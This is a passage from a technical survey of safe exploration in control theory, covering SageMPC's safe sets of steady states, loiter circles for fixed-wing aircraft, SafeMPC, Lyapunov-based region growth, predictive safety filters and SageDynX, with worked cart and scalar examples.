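In SageMPC's setting, the engineer knows the dynamics but not the constraint function $q$. Time is continuous, so the dynamics give the rate of change of the state, $\dot x = f(x, u)$, and a steady state is one where $f(x, u) = 0$ for some constant input. After $n$ measurements the algorithm works with a safe set $\mathbb{X}_n$, which must meet four conditions:

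1. It lies inside the pessimistic safe set $\mathcal{S}_n^p$.
2. It never shrinks, so $\mathbb{X}_n \subseteq \mathbb{X}_{n+1}$.
3. It is control-invariant, and a known continuous controller $\kappa_n$ keeps the system inside.
4. From any state in the set, the system can reach any other within a time $T_c$ without leaving $\mathcal{S}_n^p$.

The vehicle can wait in $\mathbb{X}_n$ indefinitely because the set is invariant and contained in $\mathcal{S}_n^p$. The set must not shrink because a plan made after $n$ measurements ends in $\mathbb{X}_n$. If the next safe set left out that end point, a vehicle already following the plan would be heading for a place with no known safe continuation. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also notes that when terminal sets change with new information, it is not enough for each set to be invariant.

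Mutual reachability matters because a trip may have to start at a different point in the set from where the last one ended. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that standard exploration algorithms tend to make a similar assumption, ergodicity: a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A rover that can get stuck in a crater violates this assumption. SageMPC requires mutual reachability only within the safe set, and separately checks for a way back from every state outside it.

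A single steady state $x_s$ trivially meets every requirement except containment. If $\mathbb{X}_n = \{x_s\}$ for every $n$, the set never changes, a constant input keeps the system in it, and there is no other point to reach. For containment, the engineer must know that $x_s$ satisfies the constraint and build this into the statistical model. Prajapat and colleagues do this in their simulations by choosing the prior so that the lower bound at the starting position is at least zero.

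### Why a set of steady states also qualifies

The larger choice is to take every steady state that the data certify with a small margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{X}_n = \{x \in \mathcal{X}^{\varepsilon} : l_n(x) \ge \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x, u) = 0 \text{ for some } u \in \mathcal{U}^{\varepsilon}\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{\varepsilon}$ and $\mathcal{U}^{\varepsilon}$ are the allowed states and inputs that keep at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from their limits. For a car this means every certified position, at any heading, with the speed at zero.

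Prajapat and colleagues prove that this set meets the four conditions. Containment follows from the definition. The set never shrinks because the algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far, and because new data about $q$ do not change which states are steady. It is invariant because the vehicle can stay at any point in the set by holding the input constant.

Proving mutual reachability requires two further assumptions. The first is that a smooth path of finite length within $\mathbb{X}_n$ connects any two states in the set. The second is local controllability, meaning that if the system can make some motion, it can also reach slightly different end points from slightly different starting points, using nearly the same states and inputs along the way.

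1. Because of the margin $\varepsilon$, there is a distance $\bar\varepsilon > 0$ such that every state within $\bar\varepsilon$ of $\mathbb{X}_n$ still lies in $\mathcal{S}_n^p$, and every input within $\bar\varepsilon$ of a holding input is still admissible.
2. Standing still for a time $\tau$ is a possible motion. By local controllability, the system can therefore move from a steady state to any state within some distance $\delta$ in time $\tau$, and stay within $\bar\varepsilon$ of where it stood.
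3. Take a path of length $\ell$ between the two states and cut it into $\lceil \ell/\delta \rceil$ pieces no longer than $\delta$. Every cut point is itself a steady state, so the system can hop from each one to the next.
4. All the hops stay in $\mathcal{S}_n^p$, and together they take at most $\lceil \ell/\delta \rceil\,\tau$, which is finite.

The vehicle doesn't have to be able to follow the path exactly. For example, a car can't slide sideways, but a driver can move it sideways by going back and forth, as in parallel parking. The proof shows only that some finite $T_c$ exists. It gives little indication of how long a sensible drive would take, because the car in the proof stops at every cut point.

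The assumption of a connecting path can fail. Soloperto, Mesbah and Allgöwer (2022), in *Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control*, point out that the steady states may form separate sets even when the constraint set is convex. For example, a one-jointed robot arm whose motor provides at most half the torque needed to hold the arm horizontal can rest only within 30° of hanging straight down or within 30° of pointing straight up. A car has the same problem if the data show that the ground beyond an obstacle is safe before they show a safe way around it. The proof then covers only one connected set of steady states at a time.

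### Moving, measuring, updating and returning

The reachable returnable set turns these conditions into an exploration method. When every round trip begins and ends in $\mathbb{X}_n$ and stays on certified ground, we can write it as $\mathcal{R}_T(\mathbb{X}_n, \mathcal{S}_n^p)$. The basic version of the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Find a state $x$ in $\mathcal{R}_T(\mathbb{X}_n, \mathcal{S}_n^p)$ where the bounds on $q$ are still at least $\varepsilon$ apart, together with a round trip through it. If there is none, stop.
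2. Drive to the start of that round trip, which takes at most $T_c$.
3. Follow the trip as far as $x$ and measure $q$ there.
4. Update the Gaussian process and its bounds.
5. Complete the trip, which ends in the safe set.

Earlier proofs for discrete domains required measuring at the most uncertain candidate. Prajapat and colleagues consider this needlessly restrictive for a vehicle that has to drive to each measurement. Their rule lets the planner measure at any sufficiently uncertain state, so it can choose one that is nearby or on the way to a goal.

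SageMPC proper skips the return trip and plans again from wherever the vehicle is, requiring the new plan to end in $\mathbb{X}_n$ too. Its goal is the best steady state in the *optimistic* reachable returnable set, which contains every state that might still turn out to be safely reachable. It measures at an uncertain certified state close to that goal, and picks another goal if the measurements rule this one out. It stops exploring once some certified state is at least as good as every state left in the optimistic set.

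Sometimes the vehicle can't reach any informative state from its current position and still get back in time. It then completes its old plan, returns to $\mathbb{X}_n$ and searches from there. Prajapat and colleagues report that this rarely happens in practice. The vehicle always has a plan, because it can complete the old one and stay in the safe set. The old plan remains safe after a measurement because neither the certified ground nor $\mathbb{X}_n$ can shrink.

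### How many measurements it takes

The number of measurements is at most $n^*$, the largest whole number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma^{-2})}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the algorithm measures only where the bounds are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so after $n$ measurements the squared widths at the measured points add up to at least $n\varepsilon^2$. The same sum stays below $C\beta_n\gamma_n$, because measurements where the interval is wide are informative and the total information available is limited. Prajapat and colleagues assume that $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, as it does for the usual kernels on a bounded domain, so the process must end.

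The bound therefore depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$, the noise, and the smoothness of $q$, which enters through $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Unlike SafeOpt's bound, which grows with the number of decisions in the reachable region, it does not rise when the engineer uses a finer grid. The size of the starting region does not appear in the bound, but the starting region does affect the driving time, which is at most $n^*(T + T_c)$.

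A second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - p$, the vehicle never violates the constraint and the final certified set $\mathcal{R}_T(\mathbb{X}_n, \mathcal{S}_n^p)$ contains every state that the vehicle could visit on a round trip through states with $q \ge \varepsilon$. The theorem requires a system that can approach the edge of the certified set and turn back, which excludes, for example, a pendulum that turns only one way. It also guarantees full exploration only relative to $\mathbb{X}_n$ and $T$, and what that includes depends heavily on the choice between one steady state and many.

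### A cart with one resting place or many

Suppose a cart starts at rest on a straight track, can accelerate and brake at up to $a$, and must complete each plan within time $T$. All the track ahead is already certified.

If the plan has to end where it began, the cart accelerates for a quarter of the time and brakes for a quarter, which brings it to a standstill at the farthest point. It then does the same in reverse. Each quarter covers $\tfrac{1}{2}a(T/4)^2$, so the cart's range is

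$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}a\left(\tfrac{T}{4}\right)^2 = \frac{aT^2}{16}.$$

If the cart may stop anywhere on certified ground, it can accelerate for half the time and brake for the other half:

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}a\left(\tfrac{T}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{aT^2}{4}.$$

With $a = 4$ m/s² and $T = 8$ s, the ranges are 16 m and 64 m. The second is four times the first because the cart has twice as long for the outward journey, and distance grows with the square of time.

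The difference grows over several trips. A cart that may stop anywhere can begin its next plan where it stopped, so the 64 m limit applies to each plan, not to the exploration as a whole. A cart that goes home after every measurement never gets beyond 16 m, however much of the track is certified from the data. Replanning without returning home lets the cart go farther, because each new plan has a full 8 seconds, but it must always be able to get home in that time, so it can never go beyond 64 m. The theorem on full exploration covers only the first 16 m. To extend that to 64 m with a single resting place, each plan would have to cover 16 seconds, which makes every planning problem larger.

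The difference is smaller early in exploration. If only the first 5 m of track are certified, both carts can take measurements anywhere on that stretch, and the cart with a fixed resting place just spends more time driving.

### The same idea in predictive control

Control engineers had already replaced the single steady state with a set of them for another reason. A conventional predictive controller steers the system to one target, and every plan must end in a terminal set around that target. If the target is far away, or an operator suddenly moves it, there may be no plan that reaches the terminal set within the planning horizon.

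*Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual solution to work from 2008. The controller chooses an *artificial reference*, which can be any admissible steady state, and plans to end at or near it. A penalty on the distance between this reference and the real target moves the system towards the target over successive plans. The constraints on the plan do not depend on the target, so a change of target can't leave the controller without a plan. This suits exploration, where every measurement may change the target.

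Krupa and colleagues illustrate the gain with what is essentially the cart in discrete time. Its position must stay within 10 units of the centre of the track, its speed within 2 and its acceleration within 0.5, and the controller plans five steps ahead. If a plan must end at rest at the centre, the controller has no valid plan for a cart at rest on most of the track, because in five steps a resting cart can move at most 3 units and stop again. If a plan may end at any steady state, the controller can always start with the cart at rest, because standing still is a valid plan. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) gives the general result that the controller can start from every admissible steady state, whatever its horizon. Krupa and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks as the horizon gets longer.

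Soloperto and colleagues applied artificial references to exploration two years before SageMPC. Their controller plans two trajectories at once. A learning trajectory may enter unknown space if that could improve performance, while a backup trajectory stays in known safe space and ends near a steady state. In their example, a car can take a slow route it knows to be free or investigate a faster one that may be blocked. A sensor, such as a laser scanner, expands the known space by revealing everything within a certain distance, so the method needs no statistical model of the constraint.

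They prove that the car never violates the constraint and that it converges to the reachable point closest to its destination. According to Prajapat and colleagues, methods of this type ensure safety but offer no principled way to guarantee that the vehicle explores the whole domain. SageMPC's theorems provide this guarantee.

### Simulations with a unicycle and a car

Prajapat and colleagues first simulated a unicycle robot, which can turn on the spot and is controlled through its linear and angular acceleration. The safe set was a single steady state. They generated 10 environments with random obstacles and ran three variants of the algorithm four times in each: the basic loop that returns after every measurement, SageMPC with replanning, and a version of SageMPC that also uses the Lipschitz constant of $q$. This last version can certify a larger region from the same data, and it measures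 only near that region's edge.

All three variants explored everything they could safely reach, and none violated the constraint. The Lipschitz version finished fastest, followed by SageMPC and then the basic loop. In a second set of 40 runs, the robot had to reach a given point, or get as close to it as it safely could, and all the variants succeeded. The Lipschitz constant helped less here because a robot heading for a goal mostly measures near the edge of the certified region anyway.

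The car demonstration used the set of steady states. A car needs room to turn, so its plans have to be curved. It was tested in three environments: in one it had to reach a goal among scattered obstacles, in another it had to get around one large obstacle, and in the third it could not safely reach the goal and settled at the best point available. It violated no constraints in any of them. Because the car could end a plan by stopping on any certified ground, the planner needed only 25 steps, compared with 80 for the unicycle. The longest planning computation took about 0.26 seconds on a laptop processor, in the environment with the large obstacle.

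These results support the theory under conditions that suit it. The researchers drew the obstacles from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm uses to model them, so the smoothness assumption held by construction, although they used a fixed confidence factor instead of the theorem's. The simulated vehicles also moved according to the planner's equations of motion. The drop from 80 steps to 25 agrees with the cart calculation, but the researchers never compared one steady state with many on the same vehicle, and the tasks differed too.

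### Aircraft that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving forward to stay airborne, so it has no steady state in which its position stays constant. In *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, Schouwenaars, How and Feron (2004) therefore generalise the steady state to a *basis state*, which is a state or motion in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely without violating a constraint. Examples are hovering for a helicopter and a loiter circle for an aeroplane. Every plan must end in a basis state, and a valid plan always exists for the same reason as in SageMPC.

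The smallest circle an aircraft can fly at speed $v$ has radius $R = cv^2$, where $c$ depends on the sideways force it can produce. The simulated aircraft flies at 2 to 4 m/s and turns by at most 30° per second, which gives a radius of about 7.6 m at full speed. It detects obstacles up to 30 m away and plans six seconds ahead. The planner checks eight points on each of two circles, one to the left and one to the right, with the obstacles enlarged to cover the gaps between points. At least one circle must be free of obstacles.

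In the test, the aircraft flew towards a goal along a corridor with a dead end beyond its sensor range. Without the loiter condition, it entered the dead end, had no room to turn, and crashed after 17 seconds. With the condition, it avoided the dead end and reached the goal after 33 seconds. When the researchers widened the dead end enough for a turn, the aircraft flew in and circled there safely but did not reach the goal, so the condition keeps the aircraft safe but does not ensure that it completes its task.

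A fixed loiter circle also meets SageMPC's four conditions, provided that the whole circle is certified from the data. The set stays the same, a constant turn keeps the aircraft on it, and the aircraft can fly round from any point on the circle to any other in at most 12 seconds here. However, an engineer has to vouch for a larger seed, which is a circle 15 m across for this slow aeroplane rather than the single point needed for a hovering drone.

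Repeating motions can play the same role as a set of steady states. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves that, for an aircraft that must stay clear of a boundary in the air, the set of all level circles at a given height and far enough from the boundary is invariant. Krupa and colleagues describe predictive controllers whose artificial reference is a repeating trajectory instead of a steady state, with similar guarantees.

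*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) found that 73% to 79% of positions in three Alpine areas allowed a valid loiter circle. The aircraft may cross the remaining ground but can't loiter there. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses valid loiter circles as the start and end of each flight in a mapping mission.

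Wind makes the problem harder because an aircraft holding a constant turn drifts downwind, and in a strong wind it may be unable to follow a tight circle over the ground. In *Safe Periodic Trochoidal Paths for Fixed-Wing UAVs in Confined Windy Environments*, Lim, Rohr and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest round area that contains a repeating path for every wind slower than the aircraft. They found that a stretched circle needs little room in light wind but up to $\pi$ times the minimum turning radius in strong wind, while a figure of eight needs twice that radius in calm air and less as the wind rises. If the aircraft switches between the two when the wind reaches about 35% of its airspeed, an area whose radius is 1.62 times the minimum turning radius is always enough. In mountain terrain, planning with this area let the aircraft safely reach up to ten times as many locations as planning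 with a single conservative loiter manoeuvre.

### Disturbances and errors in the model

Schouwenaars and colleagues assume that nothing disturbs the aircraft, and SageMPC makes the same assumption about its vehicles. Without it, a single steady state is no longer invariant. If a gust can add some $w$ to the next state, a drone hovering at $x_s$ may end up at $x_s + w$, and the controller can correct each error only after it occurs, when the next gust may add another. It can at most keep the drone in a small region around $x_s$, so in the version that Krupa and colleagues describe for disturbed systems, a robust positively invariant set replaces the point. This matters little for the cars and rovers that motivate much of this work, because brakes hold a parked car in place against almost any wind.

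The assumption of known dynamics is more serious even for a car, because a vehicle at rest is safe only if it has stopped in the right place. The cart whose plan is to stop after 64 m, at the edge of certified ground, reaches 16 m/s at the halfway point and then brakes. If the brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 36.6 m to stop instead of 32 m and stops 4.6 m past the edge. Replanning does not help, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can. With a fixed resting place, the cart turns round at 16 m and never exceeds 8 m/s, so the same error carries it only 1.1 m too far. The freedom to stop anywhere therefore allows plans that go farther and faster, but it also makes them more sensitive to errors in the model.

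SageMPC can't correct such an error by itself because it learns only the constraint. When Prajapat and colleagues addressed unknown dynamics in 2025, they replaced the steady states with a robust positively invariant set. They still required that the set never shrink and that the system be able to get from any point in it to any other, now for every model consistent with the data.

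## Starting from an invariant set with a backup controller

Several methods for uncertain dynamics start from a robust positively invariant set and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car that a simple linear controller can hold near the centre of its lane at low speed.

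Inside an invariant set with a backup controller, the learner can start taking measurements immediately, even if its model is badly wrong. It can also return to this set at the end of every later excursion.

### When an invariant interval exists

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1, \quad |x_t| \le 1, \quad |u_t| \le 0.5.$$

The engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. If $a$ is above 1, the state drifts away from zero without control, so applying no input is unsafe. With the backup controller $u = -1.1x$, the next state is $(a - 1.1)x + w$. Since $a - 1.1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, a state with $|x| \le r$ leads to one of size at most $0.2r + 0.1$, which is no larger than $r$ if $r \ge 0.125$. The input limit requires $1.1r \le 0.5$, so $r can be at most about 0.45. Every interval $|x| \le r$ with $r$ between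 0.125 and 0.45 is therefore robustly positively invariant.

The upper limit comes from this particular controller. If the controller instead applies $-1.1x$ where the input limit allows and the full input of 0.5 towards zero everywhere else, the whole range $|x| \le 1$ is invariant. From $x = 1$, the next state is at most $1.3 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9$. A simple backup controller is easier to analyse, but it may certify less than half of the range the system allows.

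Now suppose that $a$ may be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.9. At the edge $x = r$, the possible values of $ax + w$ span $1.6r + 0.2$. The controller can shift this span but not shrink it, so the span fits into an interval of length $2r$ only if $r$ is at least 0.5. If $a = 1.9$ and $w = 0.1$, the controller needs an input of at least $0.9r + 0.1$ towards zero, which the input limit allows only if $r$ is at most 0.44. No interval centred on zero meets both conditions, whatever rule the controller uses to choose its input from the current state.

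For each value of $a$, some controller keeps the system within $|x| \le 0.4$, but no single controller works for all values. The region also disappears abruptly as the range of $a$ widens around 1.1. The smallest possible invariant interval grows and the largest shrinks until they meet at $r \approx 0.45$, when the range is about ±0.78. With slightly more uncertainty, no invariant interval exists.

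The example also shows why a learner needs room to move inside the region. At $x = 0$ the next state is $u + w$, whatever $a$ is, so a system held at its steady state provides no information about $a$. At $x = 0.1$ the disturbance causes an error of ±1 in an estimate of $a$, which makes the estimate useless here, but at $x = 0.45$ the error is only ±0.22.

### Building the region from level sets

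Engineers usually can't find an invariant region by hand in this way, because real systems have several state variables. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good candidate. If $v$ decreases at every step from every state in the level set

$$\mathcal{V}(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\},$$

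then the set is positively invariant, and the system also converges to the target. Control theorists call such a set a region of attraction. An engineer can therefore check a property that concerns all future time by looking one step ahead from each state.

With uncertain dynamics, the decrease has to hold in the worst case. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, do this with a statistical model that predicts the next state as $\mu(x, u)$, with an error of at most $\beta\sigma(x, u)$. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the test for a controller $\kappa$ is

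$$v(\mu(x, \kappa(x))) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x, \kappa(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta}\tau.$$

The left side is the highest value that $v$ could take at the next state. The term $L_{\Delta}\tau$ is needed because a computer can check only a finite grid of states. $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and $L_{\Delta}$ limits how much the decrease in $v$ can vary over that distance. Very close to the target, $v(x)$ is too small to pass this test, so the method assumes that the initial controller works there.

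The test requires a lot of computation because it uses a grid. With 100 values per state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, the number of variables in a simple model of a drone.

Disturbances can push the system away from the target even when the controller acts correctly. In the scalar example, with $v(x) = x^2$, $v$ is guaranteed to decrease under the worst-case disturbance only where $|x| > 0.125$. Closer to zero, a disturbance may raise $v$, but it cannot push $|x|$ beyond 0.125. Every level set from that size up to the input limit is therefore still invariant.

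When many models are possible, one Lyapunov function must work for all of them. If each model had its own, each would produce a different region, and a state that is safe under one model could leave the region computed for another. Prajapat and colleagues describe a practical approach in their 2025 paper. They draw sample dynamics from the Gaussian process, approximate each sample near the target by a linear system, and compute a Lyapunov function common to all of them. For linear samples with matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ and a controller $u = Kx$, this means finding a positive definite matrix $P$ with

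$$(A_i + B_i K)^{\top} P\, (A_i + B_i K) \prec P \quad \text{for every sample } i,$$

where $\prec$ means that the right side minus the left side is positive definite. The function is then $v(x) = x^{\top} P x$ and its level sets are ellipsoids. If the condition holds for all the samples, it also holds for every weighted average of their closed-loop matrices $A_i + B_i K$. In the scalar example, it is enough to check $a = 0.9$ and $a = 1.3$.

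But random samples rarely include the extremes. If the engineer draws 15 values of $a$ uniformly at random from 0.9 to 1.3, the largest will be 1.275 on average, so a region that is safe for all 15 may not be safe for the true system. The linear approximation is also accurate only near the target, so the engineer has to choose $c$ small enough that the region stays safe despite the approximation error.

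### Why a valid plan always exists

Once the learner has such a region, it can plan to leave it and return. Suppose that after $n$ updates it has a set $\mathcal{F}_n$ of possible models and a safe set $\mathbb{X}_n$ with backup controller $\kappa_b$. A plan has $H$ steps, each an input or a rule for choosing one. The plan is valid if it meets the constraints and ends in $\mathbb{X}_n$ under every disturbance and every model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, even if the model changes from step to step.

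Recursive feasibility means that a controller that has a valid plan now will also have one at every later time. The proof constructs the new plan from the old one:

1. At the start, the system is in $\mathbb{X}_0$, and applying $\kappa_b$ for $H$ steps is a valid plan.
2. Suppose the system has carried out the first $h$ steps of a valid plan and the learner has updated its model. The candidate for the new plan consists of the remaining $H - h$ steps, followed by $h$ steps of $\kappa_b$.
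3. The remaining steps still meet the constraints. The old plan allowed for every model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, and new data can only remove models, so $\mathcal{F}_{n+1} \subseteq \mathcal{F}_n$.
4. These steps bring the system into $\mathbb{X}_n$, where $\kappa_b$ keeps it under every remaining model.
5. The safe set never shrinks, so $\mathbb{X}_n \subseteq \mathbb{X}_{n+1}$. The candidate therefore ends in the new safe set and is valid.

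The argument no longer holds if the backup controller fails for even one possible model, or if an update brings back a model the learner had already ruled out. Prajapat and colleagues prevent the second problem by keeping the tightest bounds found so far, as in SageMPC.

### Leaving the region and coming back

SafeMPC, the method of Koller and colleagues, requires the engineer to supply both the region and the controller. The region must be a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The learner also has a rough physical model and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error.

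For each step of a plan, SafeMPC computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the system might then be in. It pushes the previous ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the model, adds the largest possible errors of the approximation and of the Gaussian process, and encloses the result in a new ellipsoid. All the ellipsoids must meet the constraints, and the last one must lie in the safe region. The flat sides make this easy to check. An ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$ lies on the right side of the boundary $h^{\top}x \le b$ exactly when

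$$h^{\top}p + \sqrt{h^{\top} Q h} \le b.$$

Koller and colleagues couldn't prove that this planning problem has a solution at every step. If the solver finds none, SafeMPC continues with the old plan and then applies the backup controller. The system is still safe, because the bounds behind the old plan hold at all times with high probability.

Uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a plan, so longer plans are not always better. In the scalar example with $a$ between 0.9 and 1.3 and the safe region $|x| \le 0.45$, a planner that must fix all inputs in advance can bring the system back from as far as $x = 0.65$ with a one-step plan and $x = 0.77$ with a two-step plan. With three steps, the limit falls to $x = 0.58$ because the possible end points spread out too far to fit into the region.

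Feedback solves this problem in the example. If each input in the plan can depend on the state at that step, the plan can bring the system back from $x = 1$ in four steps, with worst-case states of 0.9, 0.77, 0.60 and 0.38. For the same reason, each step in SafeMPC includes a feedback correction towards the centre of the ellipsoid.

Koller and colleagues saw this trade-off in an early simulation in 2018, when they applied SafeMPC to an inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to stop it falling past a certain angle. The learner began with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. With a one-step plan it could go only slightly outside that region, and it gathered the most information with a four-step plan. With five steps it was too cautious at first, because the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was large. However, the researchers derived the safe region from the true pendulum's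 region of attraction, which an engineer working with an unknown system wouldn't know.

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) requires the system to actually return to its initial region after every trip. In one example, a robot has to carry an unfamiliar payload for astronauts. Before deployment, a neural network learns from data on many related systems, such as the same robot with different payloads. During operation, only the network's last layer adapts. The initial region $\mathcal{X}_0$ must be invariant under a nominal controller for every system in this family.

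The robot first checks whether it can reach its goal safely despite its current uncertainty. If it can't, it plans a trip that gathers information and ends in $\mathcal{X}_0$, completes the whole trip, updates the model and checks again. Recursive feasibility is easy to prove because each trip begins in $\mathcal{X}_0$, where a single step of the nominal controller is a valid trip. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the robot meets all constraints throughout the task, however long it takes.

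The drawback is that $\mathcal{X}_0$ never grows, so the robot faces the same limit as the cart that had to return after every measurement. The last trip ends in the goal region instead of $\mathcal{X}_0$, so the guarantee stops when the robot arrives, unless the goal region is also invariant.

### The same check as a safety filter

A plan that guarantees safety is often much shorter than a plan that serves the task. SafeMPC can therefore compute a safe plan and a performance plan at once. The performance plan may be longer and use a rougher estimate of uncertainty, but both plans must start with the same input. In the pendulum simulations, adding the performance plan greatly improved exploration for every plan length except one step.

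A predictive safety filter takes this separation further and lets any learning algorithm propose the input. The filter passes the input on if a valid plan into the terminal set would still exist afterward, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. Koller and colleagues note that Wabersich and Zeilinger developed a safety mechanism of this kind for general learning-based controllers at the same time as SafeMPC.

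In the scalar example, every state with $|x| \le 1$ allows a safe return, so the filter only has to keep the next state in that range. When $|x|$ is below about 0.31, the filter can accept any input. At $x = 0.9$, the next state could be as large as $1.27 + u$, so the filter accepts only inputs of −0.27 or lower. If the learner proposes 0.2, the filter applies −0.27 instead.

This makes it possible to add safety to an existing algorithm without redesigning it. According to Prajapat and colleagues, however, the algorithm then usually loses its guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy. This is expected because the guarantee assumes that the algorithm's chosen actions are carried out. A filter blocks unsafe inputs but doesn't find another way to collect the data they would have provided.

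### Enlarging the region

The 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues starts from less. The engineer provides an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small set around the target. An accurate physical model is often unnecessary for this, because most models are good near the target and get worse farther away. The theory also assumes a given Lyapunov function. The method then repeats four steps:

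1. It adjusts the policy and finds the largest level set on which the worst-case value of $v$ decreases.
2. Among the state-input pairs that cannot take the system out of this level set, it selects the one with the most uncertain outcome.
3. It drives the system to that state, with the current policy as the backup controller, and tries the input.
4. It updates the model with the result.

An exploratory input only has to keep the next state inside the level set, even if $v$ doesn't decrease. In the scalar example with the region $|x| \le 0.45$, the backup controller applies −0.22 at $x = 0.2$, but the learner may try any input from −0.5 to 0.09.

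Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with high probability the system never leaves the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the method also certifies at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same seed and is given the next value of $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ throughout the safe set. The proof assumes that the policy can drive the system to any state in the level set, which may not be possible. Their implementation keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. In simulation, the certified region for an inverted pendulum grew considerably after 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell.

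A recent method applies this idea to industrial processes. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from a linear model $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ that a known linear controller can stabilise. A Gaussian process learns the remaining non-linear part, with mean $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$. The linear controller comes with a Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^{\top}Px$, and an input is acceptable if

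$$\nabla V(x)^{\top}\big(Ax + Bu + \mu(x)\big) + \beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla V(x)\| + \lambda V(x) \le 0.$$

The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, the second is the largest effect of model error, and the third sets a minimum rate of decrease. At every step, a small optimisation finds an acceptable input close to that of the linear controller. Looking only one step ahead avoids the growth of uncertainty that limits SafeMPC. However, the system can never take a path along which $V$ temporarily rises.

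The safe set in this method consists of all states with an acceptable input. This doesn't guarantee invariance, since $V$ may decrease on the way to a state where no input is acceptable. The invariance argument holds for any level set of $V$ that lies entirely within the safe set. When no input satisfies the condition, the optimisation may relax it with a penalty, and the theorem doesn't apply to those steps.

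Tonini and colleagues simulated three connected water tanks in which every level had to stay between 45% and 87%. A controller without the safety condition let one tank fall to 44.8% with a target of 45.2%, while adding the condition prevented any violations in about 2,000 seconds. The difference is small, because the target was close to the limit and the level fell only 0.2 percentage points below it. An exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query, far too slow for a controller that acts once a second. An approximation with 20 to 40 representative points took less than 0.03 seconds.

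In a simpler system with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds, again without a violation. The set shrank in four of those rounds, however, so the recursive feasibility proof above would not apply to it. During the first three rounds, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. The system stayed safe in those rounds even though the bounds meant to guarantee its safety were wrong at most of the test points. Tonini and colleagues list the method's dependence on well-calibrated uncertainty among its limitations.

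### Learning enough to perform well

None of these methods guarantees that a system running without resets will eventually perform almost as well as if it had known the dynamics from the start. SageDynX (Prajapat et al., 2025) provides this guarantee for rewards over a finite planning horizon, but it makes stronger assumptions about the starting region.

SageMPC could drive to an informative state and measure there, but a vehicle with unknown dynamics may not arrive where it planned to. SageDynX therefore plans a path that is safe under every possible model and reaches a sufficiently uncertain state under at least one of them. If the vehicle stays close to the planned path, it passes near that uncertain state and collects informative data there. Otherwise, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the data can be used to find where.

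To make this precise, suppose that the model's error is at most $\varepsilon_c$ at every step, the disturbance is at most $\bar w$, and the system magnifies differences between states by at most a factor $L$ per step. After $h$ steps, the vehicle can then be no farther from its planned position than

$$(\varepsilon_c + \bar w)(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

If the deviation is larger, the error must have exceeded $\varepsilon_c$ somewhere. SageDynX therefore gets at least one informative measurement per plan, and it can collect only a limited number of these before the model is accurate enough.

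Like SageMPC, SageDynX doesn't have to explore everything. It stops when the reward it can already guarantee is close to the best that any remaining model allows. For very smooth dynamics, the number of measurements it needs is close to the theoretical minimum. Both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of a logarithm, but the exponent on the logarithm is four times as large for SageDynX.

The starting region must be robustly invariant with a margin $\varepsilon$. In the scalar example with $u = -1.1x$, a margin of 0.05 restricts $r$ to between 0.19 and 0.41, and no value of $r$ works if the margin is above about 0.15. The theory can require a large margin because small errors build up over a plan. With $L = 1.1$ and 31 steps, the sum in the formula above is about 182, so an error of 0.001 per step can grow to 0.18.

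SageMPC's condition of mutual reachability also applies here, but the inputs that take the system from one state to another may differ between possible models. The learner doesn't know which model is true, so it can only get close to its destination, and the margin has to cover the remaining distance.

The reward guarantee also requires the learner to already know the dynamics to within $\varepsilon_c$ throughout the region, for every admissible input. SageDynX looks for the best plan from any starting point in the region, so the vehicle must first be able to move to that point accurately. Engineers can't always meet this condition by experiment. In the scalar example, trying $u = 0.5$ at $x = 0.45$ could take the state to 1.19, outside the constraint, so the learner has to infer the effect of such inputs from safer ones. SageDynX's simpler exploration procedure is guaranteed to learn the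 dynamics safely without this assumption.

### Racing and drone simulations

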